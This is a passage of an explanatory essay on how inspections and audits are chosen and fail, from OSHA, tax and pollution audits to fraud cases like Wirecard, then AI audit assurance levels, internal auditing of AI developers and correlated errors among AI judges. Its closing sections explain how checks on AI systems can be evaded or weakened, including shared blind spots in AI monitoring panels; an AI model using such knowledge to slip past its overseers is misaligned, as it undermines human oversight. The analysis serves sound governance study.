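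The lottery also took place among workplaces OSHA had already singled out, so it doesn't show what purely random inspections would achieve. Random inspections would presumably achieve much less, because sites on the first list averaged 12.8 injuries involving time off or restricted duties per 100 workers each year, compared with 2.3 across private industry.

Random visits might still help by keeping everyone else careful. Johnson and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing uninspected workplaces just above and just below OSHA's cut-off. Those above it had faced a much higher chance of a visit, but their later injuries were no different. But OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so managers had little reason to react. The effect could be stronger if managers knew they might be inspected.

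### Inspectors' own judgment

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a more direct test of random inspection. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat on an experiment covering 960 industrial plants. The regulator doubled its inspections of some plants and had to choose the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly better than the rest.

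Duflo and colleagues favour the explanation that inspectors already knew roughly which plants to visit. When the regulator chose for itself, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Most of the random visits therefore went to plants with less to clean up. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants' pollution.

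If inspectors' judgment beats chance, a score has to beat their judgment to be worth using. In early 2016, Boston's health inspectors tried two scores for restaurants. The simple one was a restaurant's average number of violations in past inspections. The other was a machine-learning model that also used data from the review site Yelp. Inspectors ranked the restaurants in their area by how soon they wanted to visit them, then received a list that mixed their own top 15 with the top 15 from each score, in random order. In *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) compared the violations found at the restaurants each method had picked, giving serious violations more weight.

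| Who or what chose the restaurant | Average weighted violations | Share of top 20 inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 8.2 | 61% |
| Simple score | 12.2 | 32% |
| Machine-learning model | 12.7 | 31% |

Inspections chosen by either score found about 50% more problems than those the inspectors chose, and the difference between the two scores was too small to distinguish from chance. But inspectors ignored about two-thirds of the scores' suggestions. If they skipped the places they knew to be clean, the table overstates the scores' advantage. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, concludes that better predictions did not lead to better decisions, because inspectors overrode them. Inspectors did so partly to serve the department's other aims, but this did not improve results.

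The experiment had no random group, so it doesn't show how either method compares with random checks. A Google and Harvard system called FINDER allows a rough comparison between a risk score and an ordinary inspection schedule. According to *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (2026), inspectors in Las Vegas and Chicago found that 52.3% of the restaurants FINDER flagged were unsafe, compared with 22.7% in routine inspections.

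Senegal's tax authority got the opposite result to Boston. It let inspectors choose half of a year's audits and used a transparent risk score to choose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the audits chosen by the score detected 47% less evasion than those chosen by inspectors, and that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry them out. A machine-learning model would have done only moderately better than the simple score. The most likely reason for the different results is the data. Boston had years of inspection results for the same restaurants, and it moved its inspectors to new areas every two years, so the records may have held more than any one inspector knew. Senegal had only recently digitised its tax records, and its inspectors knew things about firms that weren't in them.

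### Scores that confirm themselves

A regulator sees violations only where its inspectors look. If it builds a risk score from their findings, the score reflects where they looked as well as where the violations are.

Suppose a city has 1,000 restaurants and 1,000 delivery kitchens, and its inspectors can make 100 visits a year. Nobody knows that 20% of the restaurants and 30% of the kitchens have serious violations. In the first year, inspectors visit 95 restaurants and five kitchens. They find no violations in the kitchens, which would happen by chance about one time in six. The city then builds a risk score from the results.

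| | Restaurants | Delivery kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 20% | 30% |
| Visits in year 1 | 95 | 5 |
| Violations found in year 1 | 19 | 0 |
| Rate predicted by the score | 20% | 0% |
| Visits in each later year | 100 | 0 |
| Violations found in each later year | 20 | 0 |

From the second year on, inspectors following the score visit only restaurants. They find violations on 20% of these visits, as the score predicted, so the city has good reason to think the score is accurate. Inspectors would have found 30 violations a year if they had visited only kitchens, but the city could not learn this from the data it collects.

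In October 2024, as part of a food-safety trial in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, officials used an AI model's risk predictions to help plan 100 batches of food samples. The model rated fresh food shops as very low risk, so the plan included no samples from them, which *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions* (2026) reports with approval. Skipping these shops for one month does little harm, but if officials skipped them every month, they would never learn whether the shops were still safe.

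A risk score can also reflect differences between inspectors rather than between sites. Researchers who re-examined Chicago's restaurant model found that its most influential input was which group of inspectors had made the last visit. A restaurant could move up or down the ranking because its last inspector was strict or lenient, even if nothing in its kitchen had changed.

Testing a score on past cases doesn't solve the problem, because the past cases come from the same inspections. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a model that ranks massage businesses by how likely they are to be illicit. The top tenth of its ranking contained 52.8% of the known illicit businesses, more than five times what a random tenth would contain. But this test leaves out illicit businesses that nobody has caught, and the model may miss those too if they differ from the known ones.

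A score can also perform better than the biased data suggest. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) helped researchers build a model to find severe violations at sites that handle hazardous waste, using data from only about 2% of sites. The researchers estimated from those data that the model would raise the share of inspections that found such violations by 46%. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* reports that the increase was 79% in a national field test against the EPA's own choices. The test showed that the model's list was better than the EPA's, but not how many violations there were at sites on neither list.

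To learn about those sites, a regulator has to visit some of them at random. Suppose the city chooses the sites for 20 of its 100 visits at random from the full list of 2,000. About ten will be kitchens, where inspectors should find about three violations. The chance of finding none is less than 3%, so the city will very probably discover its mistake within a year. If the score was roughly right and only 5% of kitchens had violations, the city would find one or two fewer violations a year because of the random visits.

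### Random audits of tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long kept its random checks separate from its targeted ones. According to 2019 figures, the random programme covered about 15,000 tax returns a year, which auditors examined almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, which it then put at $441 billion. It also uses them to build the score that selects returns for targeted audits. It leaves the results of targeted audits out of that score, so the score can't confirm itself as the city's did. But this means the IRS loses much of what it could learn from those audits.

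Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether one set of audits could both raise money and measure the tax gap. Their method is a weighted lottery:

1. A model predicts how much tax each return underreports.
2. The method sorts the returns into strata by predicted amount.
3. It draws more often from the high-risk strata, but picks at random within each one.
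4. To estimate the total, it divides each audit's result by the chance that the lottery would pick that return.

The city's figures show why the last step works. With the lottery in place, inspectors visit about 90 of the 1,000 restaurants and 10 of the 1,000 kitchens. If the restaurant visits are also random, each restaurant has a 9% chance of a visit and each kitchen a 1% chance. Inspectors find 18 violations in restaurants and three in kitchens, so the estimated total is

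$$\frac{18}{0.09} + \frac{3}{0.01} = 200 + 300 = 500$$

which is the true number. The estimate is right on average, but it is jumpy, because one more violation in a kitchen would raise it by 100.

Henderson and colleagues tested several methods on real random audits from 2006 to 2014. Each year, each method could select 600 returns from more than 10,000, and the audit results became available a year later. In the table, bias is how far the average estimate of underreported tax was from the truth, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimate across repeated runs.

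| How the method chose returns | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Highest predictions, with 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Weighted lottery | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |
| Weighted lottery with settings for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

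All the targeted methods found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random selection, and the differences among them were within the margin of error. They also selected fewer honest taxpayers for audit. Auditing only the taxpayers with the highest predictions gave a badly biased estimate of the tax gap, but making a tenth of the audits random removed more than half of that bias.

The weighted lottery removed nearly all of the bias but made the estimates much less precise. Combining bias and spread in the usual way, as the square root of the sum of their squares, gives a typical error of about 10% for the method with a random tenth and 25–31% for the weighted lotteries. For a single year, the method with a random tenth would therefore usually be closer to the truth. The researchers still consider it unacceptable for many public uses, because nothing guarantees that its bias will stay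 small. Averaging several years of estimates would also reduce the spread but not the bias. An agency that needs one good guess could reasonably choose the method with a random tenth, while one that must publish a defensible figure every year could reasonably choose a weighted lottery.

Random audits can also show which targeting rule to use. Pakistan's tax authority chose its audits completely at random in some years, and *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2025) used those years to estimate what an audit of each taxpayer would bring in. It then applied a targeting rule based on those estimates to years with targeted audits. The authority's actual programme lost about $1,700 per audit after costs, while the paper's rule would have earned about $2,800. The best targets were people whom an audit would lead to pay more in later years, rather than those who owed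 the most at the time of the audit. Similarly, in OSHA's data, choosing workplaces by how much a visit would help did slightly better than choosing those with the most predicted injuries.

### Small risks and new ones

Choosing some inspections at random helps when a risk score is wrong. *When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012) raises a problem that would remain even if every score were right. Most of the sites a regulator oversees are low-risk, and they get less attention when it moves inspectors to high-risk sites.

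Risk scores can miss small risks that add up. Suppose 2,000 farms wash their milking parlours into the same river, and each does £50 of damage a year. Together they do £100,000 of damage, as much as a seriously polluting factory, but each farm ranks near the bottom of a list that scores sites separately. A regulator that scored the activity across all the farms would see one large risk. The combined damage may even exceed £100,000, because a river can absorb only so much pollution.

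Low risks can also grow. Some sites are low-risk because nothing there could do much harm, but others handle something dangerous and are rated low-risk only because their managers control it well. If those managers leave, or become careless because inspectors have stopped coming, the site can become dangerous before the regulator next reviews its score.

The ratings may reflect the regulator's needs. Black and Baldwin describe departments that exaggerate their risks to get more staff, and regulators that tend to label only as many sites "high risk" as they can visit. *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2016) argues that choosing priorities always involves value judgments and politics. For example, no formula can determine how much river pollution is worth accepting to prevent one factory explosion.

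Regulators have three main answers to this criticism. The first is to set a minimum inspection frequency, so that an inspector eventually visits every site and can catch a well-run one that has deteriorated. Minimums do little about the farms, since an inspector who visits each one will still see only £50 of damage. They can also crowd out everything else, as the FDA's five-year rule did after the pandemic. Black and Baldwin cite research suggesting that longer gaps between inspections make little or no difference to how fast compliance declines, so the required visits may not need to be frequent.

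Thematic reviews, which examine one practice across many sites, suit the farms much better. An inspector could visit 30 of the 2,000 farms at random to find out whether the washing was common, and the regulator could then issue one rule for all of them instead of inspecting each. The FRC's review of audit sampling and the Federal Reserve's horizontal examinations work similarly. But someone has to suspect a problem before choosing it as a theme, so these reviews are better for measuring neglected risks than for discovering new ones.

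Random visits can reveal a new risk that nobody suspected, but how soon they do so depends on how common the risk is. If a dangerous new practice has spread to 5% of low-risk sites, 100 random visits are almost certain to include at least one of them. If it has spread to 1%, the chance is 63%, and at 0.1% it is about 10%. The inspector also has to recognise the danger, which is hard if the checklist predates the practice. All four environmental regulators in the UK and Ireland already used random inspections when Black and Baldwin surveyed their staff. Many of the staff said that changes in risk were still very hard to spot, and that they often learned of one only when somebody complained.

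## What happens when the party being checked hides things or pays the checker?

Random inspections are good at catching careless firms but much worse at catching dishonest ones. Sampling formulas, risk scores and second checks are based on the assumption that chance or bad habits determine where errors occur. But people who hide an error choose where to put it, have some idea where the checker will look, and often supply the documents the checker reads.

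The furniture maker's auditor tests 80 debts, which gives a 95% chance of including a false one if £375,000 of the £10 million is invented. Suppose the managers invented those debts and recruited accomplices to confirm them, so that the auditor detects only one in ten of the false debts tested. The chance of discovering the fraud drops to 26%, and the auditor would have to test about 800 debts to get back to 95%. Even 800 is enough only if each forgery succeeds or fails independently. If one person forged all the confirmations, an auditor who accepts the first will probably accept the rest, and a larger sample adds almost nothing.

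An auditor can use the honest mistakes they find to estimate how many similar ones remain, but a lie gives them reason to doubt everything else the same person supplied. This is one reason the SEC's staff are so strict about small deliberate errors.

### Three ways to hide something

Wirecard, a German payments company, gave its auditor evidence of money that did not exist. On paper, an Asian business brought in half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profit, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. The cash was supposedly held in trust accounts. In 2016 the auditor, EY, questioned a reply from the trustee, Citadelle, that did not match Wirecard's claim to have €150 million there. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that Wirecard's head of accounting told EY the trustee had meant "direct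 cash" rather than "trustee cash", and that Citadelle sent Wirecard a second email the same day confirming the full sum. A former manager told a Munich court that in later years he forged Citadelle's bank statements and confirmations.

In June 2020 two Philippine banks said that documents showing they held money for Wirecard were false. Wirecard then admitted that €1.9 billion of trust balances probably did not exist, as Accountancy Age's *EY’s Wirecard audit exposes potential fraud* (2020) reports. The banks had no stake in the fraud, and their answers settled a question that Wirecard's paperwork had obscured for years. Investors and creditors lost billions. Germany's audit watchdog fined EY, Wirecard's auditor, €500,000 and barred it from taking on listed audit clients in the country for two years, according to The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY’s Wirecard audits grossly negligent*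 (2024).

Ranbaxy, an Indian drug maker, fabricated test data. To set a medicine's expiry date, a manufacturer stores samples and tests them at fixed intervals, often months apart. Ranbaxy admitted running some of these tests on the same day or within a few days of each other, and giving the FDA false dates for others. An inspector who checked only that the results were complete and within limits would have found nothing wrong. The FDA learned of the fraud largely from a former employee, Dinesh Thakur, who contacted it in 2005. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty, and the company agreed to pay $500 million.

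Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the company's own 737 MAX, because the FAA delegates many of its checks to manufacturers. The practical case for this is that Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA would struggle to hire enough people to replace them. But during development, Boeing changed flight-control software called MCAS so that it could push the nose down at low speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the change. Faulty sensor readings later triggered MCAS on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the change. A jury acquitted the one who stood trial. The FAA had kept the power to approve the aircraft, but it depended on Boeing to tell it what had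 changed.

### When the client pays

Some checkers have a reason not to look too hard. Enron, an American energy company, hid debts in partnerships that it kept off its accounts, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Refusing to approve the accounts would have put all of this business at risk. The scandal destroyed Andersen. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

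One case can't show that fees caused the failure, since Andersen may have just judged badly. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but that Congress didn't adopt the idea. The researchers knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed what auditors gain from telling the truth, so they tested one with the pollution regulator in Gujarat.

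Since 1996, many highly polluting plants in the state had been required to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for false reports. Plants paid about $480 per audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit cost about $800 for a typical textile plant. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the required measurements.

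The experiment covered 473 plants and changed the system for about half of them:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
3. Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat checks, and ranged from $700 to $1,050.

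The colleges also made repeat checks at plants that had stayed under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of those plants above the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the repeat checks found 59% above it. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | Repeat checks just below the limit |
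|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform did more than attract honest auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator saved those for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. The size of the average drop depends on a few very dirty plants that had stayed under the old system, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

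The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. When the reformed system began paying auditors for accuracy in the second year, the pollution they reported rose abruptly, which suggests that the payments helped. The changes probably also depend on one another. Without repeat checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and if plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business.

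Another team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but there is no equivalent check on the value of a furniture maker's outdated stock. Two honest auditors might disagree about that value, so paying them for agreement could reward copying. The case for random assignment and central payment extends more easily to other kinds of audit.

### Who checks the auditors?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act still let companies pay their own auditors, but it created the PCAOB to inspect audit firms. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. In 2024 its inspectors reviewed parts of more than 800 audits at 171 firms, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

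The firm has no say in which audits the inspectors review. According to PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, they pick most audits because the company's accounts seem especially likely to contain a material misstatement, and some at random. In the PCAOB's description of its 2026 procedures, inspectors then concentrate on the most complex or error-prone parts of each audit, read the auditor's files, interview the team and put any suspected fault to the firm in writing. A serious fault that the firm's answer doesn't resolve goes into Part I.A of the public report, which lists audits where the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The "deficiency rate" is the share of inspected audits listed there. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

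*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the latest rates for the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **Big Four together** | **26%** | **20%** | **8%** |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

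Smaller firms tend to do worse, and the rate for all inspected firms was 39% in 2024. None of these figures is the share of all audits that are deficient. Suppose a firm has 100 risky audits and 900 ordinary ones, and that 30% of the risky audits and 5% of the ordinary ones are deficient, or 7.5% overall. If inspectors choose 50 risky audits and 14 at random from the full list, they will find a deficiency rate of about 25%. If they choose 20 risky audits and 44 at random the next year, the rate will fall to about 15% even if the firm's work hasn't improved. PCAOB's *U.S. Triennial Firms Inspection Data* warns that the inspected audits are not a representative sample and that the results are not necessarily comparable over time or between firms.

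An audit deficiency doesn't mean the company's accounts are wrong. Inspectors see the auditor's files but have no direct access to the company's managers or books. For the same reason, a good forgery in the files might look as convincing to an inspector as it did to the auditor.

George Kramer, who was a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved as much as the 2025 figures suggest. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the odds that chance explains the fall from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000. The earlier trend would have led to between 14% and 17%. The board published a staff study of the previous year's improvement but said nothing about this much larger one. The four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, which might mean that firms challenged some findings and had them removed, though Kramer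 admits this is speculation. EY credits $1 billion of spending on technology and staff for its results, and BDO's rate also fell sharply. Outsiders also can't rule out that a change in how inspectors chose audits lowered the rates.

The board's own independence has become less secure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it, but the Senate dropped the measure. The SEC, which oversees the board, has since replaced all but one of the board's members. CFO Dive reported that the SEC also approved a 2026 budget 9.4% smaller than the previous year's. In November 2026 the board approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, down from $362 million, but the SEC still has to approve it (Umesh (2026), *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

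Enforcement has weakened too. The board's financial penalties fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Its new five-year plan focuses enforcement on misconduct that has demonstrably caused financial harm. In PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*, a board member says inspections will focus more on firms' quality controls. But in June the board proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate those controls (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

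### The expectation gap

Investors who lost money on Wirecard could reasonably ask what EY's approval had meant. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what auditors promise and what the public thinks they promise. Many people take a clean audit to mean that there is no fraud, or even that the company is healthy. But an English judge in 1896 called the auditor "a watchdog, but not a bloodhound", and auditors today promise only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. Auditing standards state that audits are more likely to miss fraud than error, because people conceal fraud.

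In 1993 the accounting researcher Brenda Porter divided the gap between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors deliver into two parts. One part comes from unreasonable expectations, which no audit could meet at an acceptable cost. The other comes from reasonable expectations that auditors don't meet, either because the standards require too little or because auditors fall short of the standards. Better explanations can reduce only the first part. The profession has an interest in blaming failures on the public's misunderstanding, but misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the Wirecard case. Wirecard's investors may have expected too much of an audit, but the watchdog also found that EY's work had been grossly negligent.

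### How much would an AI auditor take on trust?

An AI developer could create the same confusion by calling its system "audited" after a three-week test. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose giving every audit of a leading AI developer one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each with a statement of what the audit could have missed.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
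|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months through the interface that customers' software uses, and reads some internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months on deeper tests, logs and interviews, and repeats some of the developer's own evaluations | That the parts nobody examined are like the rest, and that nobody is actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
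| AAL-3, high | Has full access for years and can examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Verifies continuously, down to the computer chips, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found an unknown way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

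A developer that reported safety tests it had never run, as Ranbaxy reported false test dates, might well pass an AAL-1 audit. An AAL-2 audit would be more likely to expose it, because the auditors repeat a sample of the tests. AAL-2 is much weaker against a developer that keeps a dangerous model off the list it gives auditors. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that neither AAL-1 nor AAL-2 can detect training runs that the company doesn't disclose.

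Auditors at AAL-3 would look for hidden models by accounting for computing power, much as financial auditors look for unrecorded sales in shipping documents. Suppose a developer's chips could have done 100 units of work in a year, and its declared projects used 70. The auditor can ask what happened to the other 30. Some chips will have been idle or broken, but a large unexplained gap might mean there was a secret training run. The check works only if the developer can't falsify its chip records, so AAL-4 adds tamper-evident logs and hardware tests.

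An audit can also mislead when everyone is honest. The auditors might examine a company's best-known product and miss an internal version with wider permissions and fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company. They also want an audit's conclusion to expire automatically when the company changes something the conclusion depended on.

In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable and said early pilots had taken place. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and better protection for trade secrets. That date has passed, but the forecast was conditional, so AAL-1 remains the only level with a track record. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, again with heavy investment. Nobody yet knows how to carry out these two levels,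 which are the ones that can deal with a determined liar.

They also recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The estimated fees are small for companies that spend billions on computing. It is harder to find people who understand both AI and auditing and who don't work for a developer or hope to.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because an auditor with full access could leak a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and anyone who obtained them could run the model without its safeguards. To reduce this risk, auditors could work on the company's premises, use monitored devices, or run tests inside a sealed computing environment where neither side sees the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, but only with small systems not in commercial use. One proposal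 is that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

The proposal is weakest on payment. At AAL-1, auditors would only have to disclose conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds limits such as a waiting period before an auditor can take a job with the company. The money must come from someone other than the audited developer only at AAL-3, although the proposal calls for urgent work on alternatives before then. Gujarat's experience suggests starting much earlier. Central payment and random assignment need no new technology, and they matter most when the auditor depends heavily on the client's goodwill for information. Random assignment would be harder with so few developers and qualified auditors than it was with Gujarat's 473 plants, but a central fund would still stop a developer from rewarding a lenient auditor directly.

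The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The PCAOB's recent history points to a risk in this design, because a government that appoints the board and approves its budget can weaken inspections without repealing the law that requires them.

### Auditors on the payroll and regulators for hire

Companies could get some of the benefits of deep access without letting outsiders in. Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check how a company manages its risks and report to its board rather than to the managers they check. Listed companies and banks commonly have them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2024 proposal by Jonas Schuett. It describes how an AI developer might set up internal auditing, with the work divided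 into three layers.

| Layer | Example of a question | How fast the answer goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the safeguards block dangerous requests? | Fast, as people find new ways around them |
| Surrounding systems | Would anyone notice if someone copied the weights? | More slowly |
| Governance | Can the safety team actually stop a release? | Slowest |

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly check of one model could miss the next two or three. They suggest different intervals for different layers, with quick reviews after important changes. Audits of models are the most expensive and the most likely to delay a release. Checks on governance are cheaper and stay valid longer, but they can't show whether a model is dangerous.

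An in-house audit team reduces the risk of leaks, but its members depend on the company for their salaries and careers. An outside firm is more independent but needs access to the company's secrets. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with a permanent chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists and controls what each of them sees. This could work well against carelessness and against middle managers who hide bad news from the board. It offers much less protection if the company's leaders start the deception, or if the board doesn't want to know. Schuett himself worried about whether auditors could stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders.

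Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. These regulators would have more power than auditors, since every AI developer would have to hire one and follow its rules. Competition should encourage regulators to find better and cheaper methods, and they could pay enough to attract specialists whom governments struggle to hire.

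But developers would choose and pay their regulators, much as Gujarat's plants chose and paid their auditors, and might shop for the most lenient. Hadfield and Clark's main safeguard is that the government would monitor the regulators and could take away their licences. This could work for frequent harms, because the government can compare the number of fraud cases or medical errors under each regulator. But strict and lax regulators would have the same record on a catastrophe that has never happened, so the government would have to judge their methods, which requires some of the expertise it was relying on them to provide. The threat of losing a licence may not be enough either. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors before the experiment, yet auditors still falsely reported plants as clean.

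## How does a broadly capable AI system differ from a bank or a factory?

A general-purpose AI system has no premises to visit, runs in thousands of identical copies and can change overnight. Some of these differences weaken the methods that auditors and inspectors rely on, while others give an overseer advantages that bank supervisors lack.

### Competence that human difficulty does not predict

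OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines how well AI agents do tasks the company's researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October, agents working without human help succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Task length seems to have mattered less. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

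People may also find that kind of code harder, so the gap alone doesn't prove much. In *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), top models solved all 80 programming problems in Python and JavaScript, but the best score on the same problems in an obscure language was 11.2%, though people find obscure languages awkward too. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gives the clearest comparison with people, using visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, and the best of six models scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which did very well on reasoning and coding tests, scored 3.5%. Newer models may do better, but in November *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reported that models from several developers failed elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

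Performance across occupations is just as hard to guess. In *ORQA* (2026), the best models scored 78–80% on questions about the work of healthcare practitioners and 36–43% on office and administrative support, which usually takes people far less training. The healthcare score is based on only 52 questions, so its margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, much smaller than the gap between the two fields.

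Auditors would divide such a mixed population into strata using features they can see, such as whether an invoice is overdue. The overseer of an AI system may not know how to divide its tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how small changes in phrasing, length or formatting can turn success into failure, so two tasks that look alike may belong in different strata. The FRC's rule that audit firms certify an AI tool for one use at a time comes closest to an answer, but a general-purpose system may have thousands of uses.

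A team at Google DeepMind has proposed a way to measure the unevenness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, express a model's score *x* on each task as a distance from the human average *μ*, in human standard deviations *σ*:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Their "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of these *z* values across tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 2.0 standard deviations above the expert average in a maths contest and 1.0 below the human average on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.5. A model that beat people by the same margin at everything would score zero. The individual *z* values are more useful than the index for deciding what to check, because the index doesn't show which tasks the model is weak at.

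### One fault in every copy

Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistake wherever the same situation arises, whereas if one mechanic misunderstands a repair, others may still do it properly. Aircraft can share design faults in the same way, as every 737 MAX carried the faulty MCAS software. Shared faults do help the overseer, because an inspector who finds a fault in one copy of a model knows that the others probably have it. If she finds a dirty mixing tank in one factory, she learns little about the next factory.

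Different models share faults too, which matters because many companies use one AI to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. This rate was higher for more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

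A panel of AI judges is therefore worth fewer opinions than it has members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated the number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

For nine models from seven families, *φ* was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people often read these sentences differently, so some of the shared errors may be defensible. *SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check product data, and its 21 set-ups were worth about 2.6 independent votes. That panel still outperformed each of its members, whereas Kohli's best single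 judge roughly matched or beat Kohli's panel.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim. If the checkers wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

| False claims each checker accepts | Correlation of errors | False claims both accept |
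|---|---|---|
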